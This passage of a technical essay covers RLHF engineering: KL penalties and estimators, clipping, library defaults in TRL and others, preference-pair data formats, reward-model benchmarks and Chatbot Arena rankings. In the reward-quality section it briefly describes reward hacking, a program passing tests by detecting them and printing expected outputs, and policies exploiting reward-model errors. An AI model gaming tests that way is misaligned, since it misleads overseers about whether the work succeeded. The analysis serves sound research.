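The fine-tuning library Unsloth used to force β to zero whenever a user selected DAPO. In November 2025, it began to accept the user's value and show a warning instead (Unsloth, 2025). According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, open-instruct, the training code of the Allen Institute for AI, still applies a fixed β of 0.05 in the loss. According to the same lecture, TRL once included Ziegler and colleagues' controller for β, but TRL's developers deleted it in a later rewrite.

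### Why the quality of the reward matters

The 2025 studies are consistent with the earlier evidence for the penalty. A moderate penalty worked best in the InstructGPT sweep, but the rewards there came from a learned model that could be wrong. Ivison and colleagues found that the right β depends on the reward model even within RLHF. Their PPO runs tolerated a weaker penalty with a 70-billion-parameter reward model than with a 13-billion-parameter one. The penalty is less necessary when the reward is more accurate, and a correct check of an answer is close to a perfectly accurate reward.

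The KL penalty can also fail when the reward model makes very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies reward models whose errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose the reference policy writes a useless response once in a million times, and the reward model overrates it by 1,000 points. A policy that writes it 1% of the time gains 10 points on average. Its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.08 nats, so at β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.008 points.

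An even rarer response can produce the same gain with less divergence. If the reference policy writes it once in 100 million times and the reward model overrates it by 10,000 points, the new policy needs to write it only 0.1% of the time to gain the same 10 points, which is a divergence of 0.01 nats. If errors keep growing at this rate as responses get rarer, a policy can get an arbitrarily high reward while staying very close to the reference and becoming no more useful. By contrast, if the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a policy within 0.08 nats can gain at most 0.4 points from them.

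Kwa and colleagues measured several open reward models and found results consistent with light tails, so their argument is more a warning about rewards developers might use in future than an explanation of past failures.

A reward of 0 or 1 can't have errors of this size, but it can still be wrong. A program may pass a set of tests by detecting them and printing the expected output. If the starting model writes such a program once in 1,000 attempts, a model trained to always write it has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the starting model, the same as if it always wrote an equally rare honest solution. At β = 0.001, the penalty in either case is 0.007 points, too little to discourage either behavior. Better tests would help more with this problem than a larger β.

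### Two estimators and two places to put them

Developers who keep the penalty have to estimate the KL divergence from responses that the policy has just written. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, examined the two usual approximations. For each token, let ρ be the reference policy's probability divided by the current policy's. The estimators are

$$\text{K1} = -\log \rho, \qquad \text{K3} = \rho - 1 - \log \rho.$$

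Suppose the next word can only be "yes" or "no". The reference policy finds them equally likely, but training has reduced the probability of "yes" to 10%. K1 is then −1.61 for "yes" and 0.59 for "no", while K3 is 2.39 for "yes" and 0.14 for "no". Both average 0.37 nats, the true divergence, when weighted by how often the policy now writes each word. Many developers prefer K3 because it varies less from sample to sample and is never negative.

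Training, however, uses the slope of the divergence, and an estimator with the right average can give the wrong slope. If $K$ is the estimate for a response $y$, the correct slope is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[K] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta K + K\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The first term describes how the estimate for a given response changes with the weights, and the second describes how the mix of sampled responses changes. When developers add the estimate to the loss, the software computes only the first term, because it can't differentiate through the sampling. When they subtract the estimate from the reward, the software computes only the second. The first term averages to zero for K1, so K1 in the reward is the only one of the four combinations that gives the correct slope.

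In the example, a correct penalty should make "yes" more likely again. The table shows how each combination affects the log-odds of "yes" and what Shah and colleagues saw when they trained language models on fresh responses.

| Estimator and place | Average slope in the example | Training of language models |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.20 toward the reference (correct) | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
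| K3 in the reward | 0.20 away from the reference | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | 0.40 toward the reference | Stable |

K1 in the loss has no effect on average, so it only adds noise to training. K3 in the reward is worse. It penalizes "yes" by 2.39 and "no" by 0.14, so the policy learns to avoid "yes", which it was already writing too rarely. Shah and colleagues saw collapses at all four values of β they tried, from 0.05 to 1.

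GRPO popularized using K3 in the loss. The gradient of this term matches the per-token forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference policy's choices, rather than the divergence in the stated objective, which averages over the current policy's. Many GRPO users were therefore applying a reasonable penalty that differed from the one they had written down. The stated divergence is highest when the policy often produces text that the reference rarely would, while the forward divergence is highest when the policy stops producing text that the reference often would. If training cuts the probability of "yes" from 50% to 0.1%, K3 in the loss pushes it back up about 70 times as hard as the stated penalty would. If training instead raises a word's probability from 0.1% to 50%, K3 in the loss pushes it down less than a third as hard as the stated penalty would.

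Shah and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by training two models on competition mathematics, with five responses per problem and the starting model as the reference. They then tested the models on other mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Both models did better with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss.

| Model | Gain on mathematics | Gain on science questions |
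|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, at β = 0.05 | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

These gains are relative, so a 10% gain would raise a score of 50 to 55. The advantage was consistent, but the subjects that benefited more varied by model. This variation means the results weakly support a general rule that the correct slope mainly helps on unfamiliar tasks.

The comparison also used the same β for both forms, which doesn't make the penalties equally strong. In the yes-or-no example, K3 in the loss is twice as strong as K1 in the reward. Scores fell as β rose in both forms, so the advantage of K1 in the reward may come partly from being the weaker penalty. Among the values tested in ordinary training, the smallest β did best, which supports developers' decision to remove the penalty.

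Developers can easily correct the error in K3 by adding the estimate to both the reward and the loss, which recovers both terms of the formula. In the example, a slope of 0.40 toward the reference and a slope of 0.20 away from it combine to give the correct slope of 0.20 toward it. Multiplying each token's K3 term in the loss by the ratio of the current policy's probability to the sampling policy's has the same effect. DeepSeek used this correction in its V3.2 model, and Hugging Face added it to TRL in version 0.26.0, after the library had turned the penalty off by default.

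### Old responses and long runs

The best evidence for keeping a KL penalty with verifiable rewards comes from asynchronous training. Generating long responses is slow, so large training systems often have some machines generate responses while others update the weights. Each update then relies on responses from an older policy, which can make training unstable.

Shah and colleagues tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. They varied how outdated the responses could be, using asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20. Training was unstable without a KL penalty, and either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss stabilized it. A larger model trained on mathematics at asynchrony level 10 showed the same pattern, and K1 in the reward again scored higher on every test.

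The penalty in the Countdown runs was small. With β = 0.005, subtracting it from the reward would lower the score of a policy that had drifted 20 nats by only 0.1 points. Its effect is also hard to explain as protection from a faulty reward, since the program checks answers exactly. The penalty seems to have worked here by limiting the effect of noisy updates. None of the four combinations gives the correct slope when the responses are old, so the theoretical case for K1 in the reward doesn't fully explain its success in these runs.

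Nvidia researchers gave a different argument for the penalty in ProRL, a training recipe published in May 2025. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles. They noted that developers who dropped the penalty had often started from base models. Their own model could already write coherent chains of reasoning, so drifting from its starting point could damage it more.

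"ProRL" (2025) reports that with a fixed reference policy, the KL term eventually grew until it dominated the loss and progress slowed. The researchers therefore periodically replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the model and reset the optimizer. DeepSeek had also updated its reference policy at intervals while training R1.

The exact formula for the best policy shows what such resets do. If training reaches the optimum before each reset, the policy after $n$ rounds is proportional to

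$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,n\, r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original starting model. Five rounds at β = 0.04 have the same target as one round at β = 0.008. With enough resets the penalty places almost no limit on total drift, but it still limits drift within each round. ProRL's model improved substantially in all its subjects, although those gains reflect the whole recipe, including more varied problems and a long training run, and don't isolate the penalty.

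### Drift from the sampling policy

Developers who dropped the KL penalty usually kept some limit on how far the policy moves from the version that generated the responses. PPO and GRPO limit this movement by clipping. They compute the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when it was generated. Once a token in a good response has become 20% more likely, it stops contributing to the update.

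Symmetric clipping leaves little room for a rare token's probability to increase. On one batch of responses, a probability of 1% can rise only to about 1.2%, while one of 80% can rise to 96%. DAPO therefore raised the upper limit from 20% to 28% to let the policy explore unusual choices more easily, and kept the lower limit at 20%.

Clipping limits how much the policy can change on each batch, but not over a whole run. A token that becomes 20% more likely on each of ten successive batches ends up about six times as likely as it began, and clipping does nothing to reverse the change. A KL penalty applies for as long as the policy differs from the reference model. Clipping also has no effect when training uses each batch for a single update, as TRL does by default, because the current policy and the sampling policy are then the same. With β also at zero, such a run relies mainly on the learning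 rate and gradient clipping to keep changes small, as the contributor of the 2025 pull request had proposed.

In practice, the two policies differ slightly even then. Developers typically generate responses with fast software such as vLLM and update the weights with a separate program. The two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token because of rounding and hardware-specific shortcuts. According to *GRPO Trainer*, part of Hugging Face's documentation for a 2026 version of TRL, this mismatch biases the updates and can destabilize training.

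The standard correction is importance sampling, which weights each token by its probability in the training program divided by its probability in the generating program. If the two give 33% and 30%, the weight is 1.1. Very large weights would let a few tokens dominate an update, so TRL truncates or masks them. With an upper limit of 2, truncation reduces a weight of 5 to 2, while masking sets it to zero, which discards the token. Weighting whole responses is riskier because small errors multiply. If the training program's probability is 1% higher for every token in a 1,000-token response, the weight for the response is about 21,000.

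Another option in TRL is SAPO, from Alibaba's Qwen team, which replaces the hard limit with a gradual one. It multiplies a token's contribution by a factor that equals 1 when the two policies give the token the same probability and shrinks as those probabilities diverge. At the default setting for good responses, a token that has become three times as likely keeps 42% of its weight, whereas ordinary clipping would give it none.

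TRL makes these corrections by default, truncating importance weights when vLLM generates the responses. The 2026 documentation keeps β at zero, which leaves the KL penalty off, and gives the same reasons as in 2025. Hugging Face also lists a β of zero for GSPO, another of the Qwen team's algorithms, which clips whole responses instead of tokens. The source for that setting is a comment on GitHub.

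The Chinese company Z.ai also removed the KL term from its version of GRPO when training GLM-5, a model for coding and agent tasks released in February 2026. It did this to speed up learning, and it masked tokens whose probabilities differed too much between the training and generating programs. DeepSeek kept the KL penalty for V3.2 in December 2025 but varied its strength by subject. It reported that mathematics could do better with a weak penalty or none.

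## Libraries, data formats and leaderboards that carry the defaults, 2019–2026

DeepSeek writes its own training code, so it can choose a different KL penalty for each subject. Most developers outside the large labs start from a public library, train on public data and check the result on a public leaderboard, so they inherit the choices of the people who built those tools. A tool blocks an alternative that it has no way to run, record or score, but only discourages one that a developer can get by changing a setting or writing a little code.

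### From OpenAI's code to TRL

OpenAI released the code for Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 experiments, and in 2020 Leandro von Werra began TRL as a version of the same method for models in Hugging Face's Transformers library. When Hugging Face released version 1.0 of TRL in March 2026, it wrote that PPO had "made one architecture look canonical" until DPO and then GRPO changed which parts were needed. By then the library had more than 75 training methods.

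Other projects, such as the fine-tuning tools Unsloth and Axolotl, run on top of TRL and have thousands of users between them. If TRL's maintainers renamed an argument or changed a default, the change reached those projects at once and "became someone else's incident". That gives maintainers a reason to leave defaults alone, whether or not they still think them best. The burden of switching resembles the one David described for typists, and it falls mostly on people who had no part in the decision. Hugging Face still changed one default in 2025, when it turned off GRPO's KL penalty.

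Version 1.0 formally divided the library into stable and experimental methods. Hugging Face promised not to break code that uses the stable methods without releasing a new major version, but it can change or remove experimental ones in any release. The stable methods included supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reward modeling, GRPO and its close relative RLOO. ORPO and KTO were experimental, although Hugging Face called KTO's return to the stable group a high priority in one edition of its *KTO Trainer* guide.

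Hugging Face decides which methods to promote from experimental to stable by weighing how many people use them against how much work they take to maintain. This is sensible for a small team, but it can reinforce an early lead, because cautious users will prefer a stable method and so add to its user count. Methods have still moved between the two groups, and KTO was back among the stable ones by version 1.11.0, later in 2026, according to Hugging Face's *TRL*. ORPO was still experimental, as were Munos and colleagues' Nash-MD, which drops the Bradley-Terry model, and PPO, the algorithm the library was first written for.

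### One loss in one trainer, fifteen in another

TRL's program for training reward models builds in two of the three defaults, the logistic preference model and the single-number reward. The 2026 edition of Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* guide derives the program's loss from the Bradley-Terry model and lists no setting for a different loss. The program also fixes the number of outputs at one, the only model setting that the user can't override. A developer can still replace the logistic curve by changing a short line in a modified version of the program, but a reward with several components would take more work.

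Changing the loss is much easier for DPO users. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* guide lists fifteen losses, and a user selects one by typing its name. The default is "sigmoid", the logistic loss. The alternatives include the hinge loss, IPO, a length-corrected loss taken from SimPO, and a "robust" loss that assumes some labels are wrong, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. Changing only the name may not test these alternatives fairly. As the earlier comparison of DPO and IPO showed, the same β permits far less drift under IPO, so a user who keeps β fixed will test IPO at a value chosen for DPO.

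Other companies copied this design along with its default. The documentation of PyTorch's *DPOLoss*, part of the library torchtune, cites a line of TRL's code as its basis. The chipmaker Cerebras also based its DPO loss on TRL. Both implementations default to the logistic loss with β = 0.1 and also offer two of the main alternatives, the hinge loss and IPO.

Hugging Face compared TRL with eight other libraries when it released version 1.0. The table shows five of the nine.

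| Library | Downloads a month | Training on preferences | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | 3.0 million | DPO, KTO, ORPO, SimPO, IPO and others | PPO, GRPO, RLOO and others |
| torchtune | 370,900 | DPO only | PPO |
| veRL | 101,600 | None | PPO, GRPO, RLOO, DAPO and others |
| LLaMA-Factory | 25,600 | DPO, KTO and ORPO, through TRL | PPO, through TRL |
| OpenRLHF | 3,600 | DPO only | PPO, GRPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++ |

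Download counts probably exaggerate TRL's lead, because automated systems often reinstall the same package. veRL has more GitHub stars than TRL, and developers have tested it on models with 671 billion parameters. The comparison also comes from Hugging Face, which maintains TRL, and its "DPO only" label slightly understates what torchtune has offered, since torchtune's DPO code has included other losses. Still, a developer who trains on preference pairs with OpenRLHF or torchtune will find DPO first and may find no other method.

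OpenRLHF and veRL specialize in running reinforcement learning across many machines. They continue the last step of the 2019 recipe more than the other libraries do, and veRL, which ByteDance started, has no program for preference pairs. veRL leaves the KL term in the loss off by default, but its guide *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* instructs users to turn it on for GRPO, with a coefficient of 0.001. TRL's default settings omit the penalty, so two people could both report using GRPO when only one of them trained with it. The veRL guide also departs from the original GRPO in how the loss is averaged over tokens, because the original method may be unstable on long chains of reasoning.

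Nvidia provides the clearest case of blocking. Version 0.4.0 of its NeMo RL library supported only Bradley-Terry reward models, according to NVIDIA's *Reward Model Training in NeMo RL*. Yet in Nvidia's 2024 tests, the best reward model had combined the Bradley-Terry loss with regression on ratings. The library was still in an early version, and the restriction may reflect the order in which engineers added features more than anyone's view of the evidence.

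### What a preference pair leaves out

The usual data format goes back to HH-RLHF, the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Anthropic published in 2022. Each record contains two versions of a conversation, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Anthropic's annotators also indicated how strongly they preferred one answer, but the published comparisons omit these ratings and don't identify the annotators. Researchers therefore can't use HH-RLHF to study directly whether annotators fall into groups with different tastes, whatever loss function they train with.

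In 2023, an early edition of Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* guide called for data in "a very specific format" and used HH-RLHF as its example. Later libraries adopted the same two fields, chosen and rejected. NVIDIA asks for a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, and the data class in PyTorch's TorchRL library splits each comparison into chosen and rejected halves.

UltraFeedback, also from 2023, started with far more information. It collected four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts and used GPT-4 to rate every response from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To train Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, Hugging Face reduced the sixteen ratings for each prompt to one ordered pair. The response with the highest average rating became "chosen", and one of the other three, picked at random, became "rejected".

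Suppose the four averages are 4.75, 4.5, 3 and 1.5. The first response is always chosen, and the rejected one may score 0.25, 1.75 or 3.25 points lower. DPO treats all three pairs the same. The average also hides trade-offs. A response rated 5, 5, 5 and 3 ranks above one rated 4, 4, 4 and 5, although the second scores two points higher on helpfulness. GPT-4 gave all the ratings, so there were no annotator identities to discard and no disagreements between people to record.

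The researchers picked a response at random because always taking the worst one would have made the pairs easier and less varied. The resulting model, Zephyr, scored higher than Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades the answers. That success made DPO on UltraFeedback pairs a standard starting point. TRL's introductory examples for DPO and for reward modeling both load a version of the paired dataset, as does the *Reward Model Training* guide for EasyDeL, another library.

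Unlike HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback is still available with all its ratings, so the reduction to pairs discourages other methods without blocking them. A developer can still fit a regression to the ratings, or train separate scores for honesty and helpfulness. A 2025 edition of Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* guide also explained how to keep part of the information in the paired format by adding a column with the difference between two ratings, which the loss used as a margin, as in Llama 2. The explanation of the loss in the 2026 edition leaves this out.

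Lambert writes in his textbook that reducing ratings to pairs is the most common practice and that margins never became standard. He also reports that Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank as training scaled up. Nvidia, however, improved its reward model by giving more weight to strong preferences. Discarding preference strength seems to make reward models slightly worse, and the effect is smaller for some developers than for others.

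### The missing ties

Annotators often find two answers equally good, but the chosen/rejected format cannot record a tie. In the 2026 guide to TRL's reward trainer, the first step in converting 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes to this format is to delete the ties. Large developers have also avoided close pairs. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) reports that Meta discarded pairs of similar responses when it trained Llama 3 with DPO, and that the developers of Qwen2 kept only the responses their reward model scored highest and lowest. It calls the process wasteful because people have already spent money and effort on the discarded judgments.

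Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, point out that ties matter for measuring the strength of preferences, which is what a Bradley-Terry reward model is supposed to learn. A model that the statisticians Rao and Kupper published in 1967 shows why. It assumes that a judge declares a winner only when one option seems better by more than some threshold $\alpha$. If A's score exceeds B's by $\Delta$, then

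$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\Delta - \alpha), \qquad P(B \text{ wins}) = \sigma(-\Delta - \alpha),$$

and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie.

With $\alpha = 0.5$, two equally good responses tie 24% of the time. If A is one point better, A wins 62% of the time, B wins 18% and they tie in the other 20%. Deleting the ties leaves A with 77% of the remaining comparisons, which corresponds to a lead of 1.23 points in a Bradley-Terry model. Christiano and colleagues (2017) instead counted each tie as half a win for each response, which here would give a lead of 0.94 points. Deleting ties therefore exaggerates the gaps between scores, and in this example it has the same effect on the final policy as lowering β by about a fifth.

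Someone who tunes β by trial and error will correct for much of this without noticing. Clear pairs are also more likely to have correct labels, so there is good reason to favor them when labels are noisy. But this isn't a safe rule, because Stiennon and colleagues found that removing low-confidence pairs made their reward model less accurate.

### RewardBench

Reward models had no common test until 2024. Developers mostly used held-out comparisons from existing datasets, where disagreement among annotators limited accuracy to 60 to 70%. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test built from pairs in which one answer is better for a verifiable reason, such as a bug or a factual error in the other. The score is the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher reward.

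This does not force anyone to use the Bradley-Terry loss. ArmoRM, which led the ranking of open models that Lambert and colleagues published, predicts ratings for many separate qualities and then combines them. The second-place model was a preference model that reads both responses together, like the one in Nash learning. The leaderboard also included ordinary chat models prompted to say which answer is better.

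The test checks only the order of the two scores. A reward model that puts the right answer ahead by 0.01 points gets the same full credit as one that puts it ahead by 1 point, although at β = 0.1 reinforcement learning would barely favor the right answer with the first model and strongly favor it with the second. A leaderboard of this kind therefore can't show whether the logistic loss spaces scores correctly, which is the main way it differs from a method that only ranks.

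RewardBench also became a poor way to choose among the top reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among these models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after RLHF. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced a successor, *RewardBench 2*, and noted that scores on the two versions agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own. They took this as a sign that developers may have tuned their models to the first version.

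### RewardBench 2 and its predictions

The new benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are questions from real users that no earlier test had included. In most categories the reward model has to score one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing yields 25% instead of 50%. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower. Part of that drop comes from the format, because a model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would put the right answer above all three others only 73% of the time if its errors were independent.

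A more interesting change is a category called Ties, with 102 prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", that have several equally good answers. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the spread among the right ones. If "red" scores 3, "green" scores 2 and the best wrong answer scores 0.5, the spread is 1 and the gap is 1.5, so the model passes. If "red" scored 5, the spread would be 3 and the model would fail. The category tests the spacing of scores as well as their order, and it penalizes a reward model that would train a policy to always answer "red".

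The category doesn't fit evaluations in which a judge must name one winner, because the judge can't indicate that two answers are equally good. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which asks judges to pick the best of four responses, left the category out and used the other 1,763 prompts.

Malik and colleagues then examined whether benchmark scores predict how well reward models work in use. They had a Tülu 3 model write 16 answers to each of a range of test questions, and had 113 reward models pick the best. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87. They also trained the same Tülu model by reinforcement learning, using PPO with each of 17 reward models. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced poor policies, but those scoring anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced similar policies, roughly as good as the comparable DPO model. Some of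 the highest-scoring reward models barely helped, because they had started from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different prompts.

Malik and colleagues attribute the difference to this mismatch between reward model and policy, and their experiments support this explanation. The type of test may also contribute, because picking the best of 16 answers uses only the order of the scores, which is what most of the benchmark measures, while PPO also responds to the size of the gaps between them. Malik and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Razin and others that how well a policy learns from a reward model depends on the variance of the model's scores as well as its accuracy.

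Malik and colleagues advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than downloading the model itself. But they validated the benchmark using only the usual methods, training their own reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss and running PPO with a KL penalty at β = 0.05. Their results therefore can't show how well the benchmark would predict success with a different preference model or without the penalty.

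### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

On Chatbot Arena, visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one or declare a tie. When the site opened in 2023, it ranked models by their Elo ratings, which it updated after every vote:

$$R_A \leftarrow R_A + K(S - E), \qquad E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

$S$ is 1 if model A wins, 0 if it loses and 0.5 for a tie. $E$ is the expected result, calculated from the ratings using the Bradley-Terry formula in different units. One point on a reward model's scale equals about 174 Elo points, so a model rated 174 points above its opponent should win 73% of the votes between them.

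In chess, recent games should count for more, because players improve and decline. In the code that the organizers published, $K$ was 4. At that value, when opponents are evenly matched and their ratings stay fixed, the influence of a vote falls by half over the next 120 or so. The rating of a model with 26,000 votes would then depend mostly on the last few hundred. A language model with fixed weights doesn't change, so discounting its older votes wastes good data. In December 2023, the organizers kept the logistic model of choice but began estimating the ratings from all the votes at once, by fitting a single Bradley-Terry model. This is Zermelo's solution to the tournament problem. The order of the votes no longer mattered, and the ratings became more stable.

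The Bradley-Terry formula suits ranking models better than reward modeling. Each model collects thousands of votes, and Zermelo's property ensures that its expected wins match its actual wins. The organizers also computed margins of error that don't require the Bradley-Terry model to be exactly right. Cycles seem to be rare in rankings of whole models, since Xu and colleagues found none among 20.

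Voters may also be swayed by length and formatting. In August 2024, the organizers added these to the formula:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(r_A - r_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big),$$

where each $z_k$ measures how much the two answers differ in one aspect of style and $\gamma_k$ is its estimated effect. The aspects were length, headings, lists and bold text, and length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The corrected ranking became the standard view in 2025.

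AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, took a similar approach. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted the formula

$$P(\text{model beats baseline on } x) = \sigma\big(a + b \tanh(d_x) + c\, g_x\big),$$

in which $a$ is the model's general advantage, $d_x$ is the difference in length and $g_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction. They then set $d_x$ to zero and averaged the predictions, which estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Before the correction, telling the baseline model to be brief or wordy moved its win rate against its own normal answers from 23% to 64%. Afterwards the range was 42% to 52%.

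Both corrections show that the logistic model can be extended when someone finds a flaw in it. But they assume that the effects add together, and can't distinguish padding from an answer that is longer because it contains something the user needed.

### Trained and ranked on the same assumption

By 2024 a developer could train a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss, choose it by its RewardBench score, train a policy on it, tune that policy on AlpacaEval and submit it to Chatbot Arena. The logistic link function appears at three of these stages. "Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" cites agreement with Arena as evidence for its length correction, which raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena votes can also be used as training data. An example in TRL uses a set of 55,000 votes but deletes the ties, which Arena counts as half a win.

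The repeated use of the logistic curve probably does little harm. Other curves would give nearly the same ranking, since a model that wins more votes against the same opponents would still come out ahead. Reducing preferences to a single score is more of a concern. Suppose 70% of users prefer chatbot A because it is brief and 30% prefer chatbot B because it is thorough. The Bradley-Terry fit puts A 147 points ahead, which looks like a large difference in quality, even though 30% of users would be better off with B. A reward model trained on the same users' choices would also favor brevity. The leaderboard would then appear to confirm that the training had worked, and neither score would show that a minority of users preferred thorough answers.

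Arena publishes separate rankings for coding, mathematics and various languages, which helps when preferences depend on the subject but not when people who ask the same question want different answers.

### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

Critics also object that Arena gives some companies more chances to compete than others. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena with an unreleased experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later placed 32nd. The same month, Singh, Nan and colleagues, including Sara Hooker, who wrote *The Hardware Lottery*, published *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, and that a few companies could run such tests and publish only the best result.

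Publishing only the highest-scoring of several model variants is best-of-N sampling with models in place of responses, and it likewise tends to overestimate the winner. If 27 equally good variants each receive a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points too high on average. The Bradley-Terry fit does not correct for this selection.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. When they trained a model on a mixture that was 70% Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automatic test made of Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They found that Arena had stopped showing 205 models to voters without announcing it, far more than it listed as retired. A Bradley-Terry fit compares old models with new ones through chains of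 shared opponents, so it becomes less reliable when many of those opponents disappear.

Arena's organizers disputed much of this. They replied that every developer could test unreleased models under a policy published in 2024, that some developers chose to submit more of them, and that the paper's simulations overstated the advantage. They declined to publish scores for unreleased variants, arguing that nobody else could check them, but said they would revise how they choose which models to show. Their reply is partly convincing on selection, because a company that tests 27 genuinely different models and releases the one people like best has improved its product, and only the part of its lead that comes from chance is misleading. The reply is less convincing on the unequal shares of data.

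These problems do not depend on the logistic formula, since a table of plain win rates would reward private testing just as much. The leaderboard is linked to the defaults through what it encourages developers to optimize. If a high Arena score brings customers and investors, developers have a reason to optimize the average preference of Arena's voters, and a method that better served users who disagree with each other would not raise that score.

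### What shared tools make possible

Shared formats made much of the evidence against the defaults possible. Ivison and colleagues could train one model on each of 14 preference datasets because all of them could be expressed as chosen and rejected responses. RewardBench scored more than 80 models with the same code and exposed a weakness in DPO. A 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model trained with DPO and used as a reward model correctly ranked only 53% of the pairs from older human datasets, compared with about 74% for leading reward models. Without an agreed format, a critic of the Bradley-Terry loss would have to build the data, the baseline and the test before making any comparison.

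The libraries have also made alternatives easier to try. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* lists settings for reproducing many published methods, so a user can copy DeepSeek-R1's small KL penalty or DAPO's lack of one in a few lines. The coverage has gaps; for example, TRL still lacks the part of DAPO that resamples prompts whose responses all earn the same reward. Hugging Face says it avoids building general structures around current practice. It says a structure designed for PPO's reward models would have been obsolete twice by 2026. An early attempt to unify the ways of judging answers was hardly used.

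Alternatives have spread most easily when they accept the existing data. KTO was designed to work without pairs, but according to Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* guide, the program also accepts a paired dataset and splits it, labeling each chosen response good and each rejected one bad. This requires no new labels, but a response that lost narrowly to an excellent one now counts as bad. Paired data can't be converted this way for methods that need ties, preference strengths or the annotator's identity. TRL's fifteen DPO losses differ in how they use the chosen and rejected responses, but none takes the annotator's identity or confidence as input.
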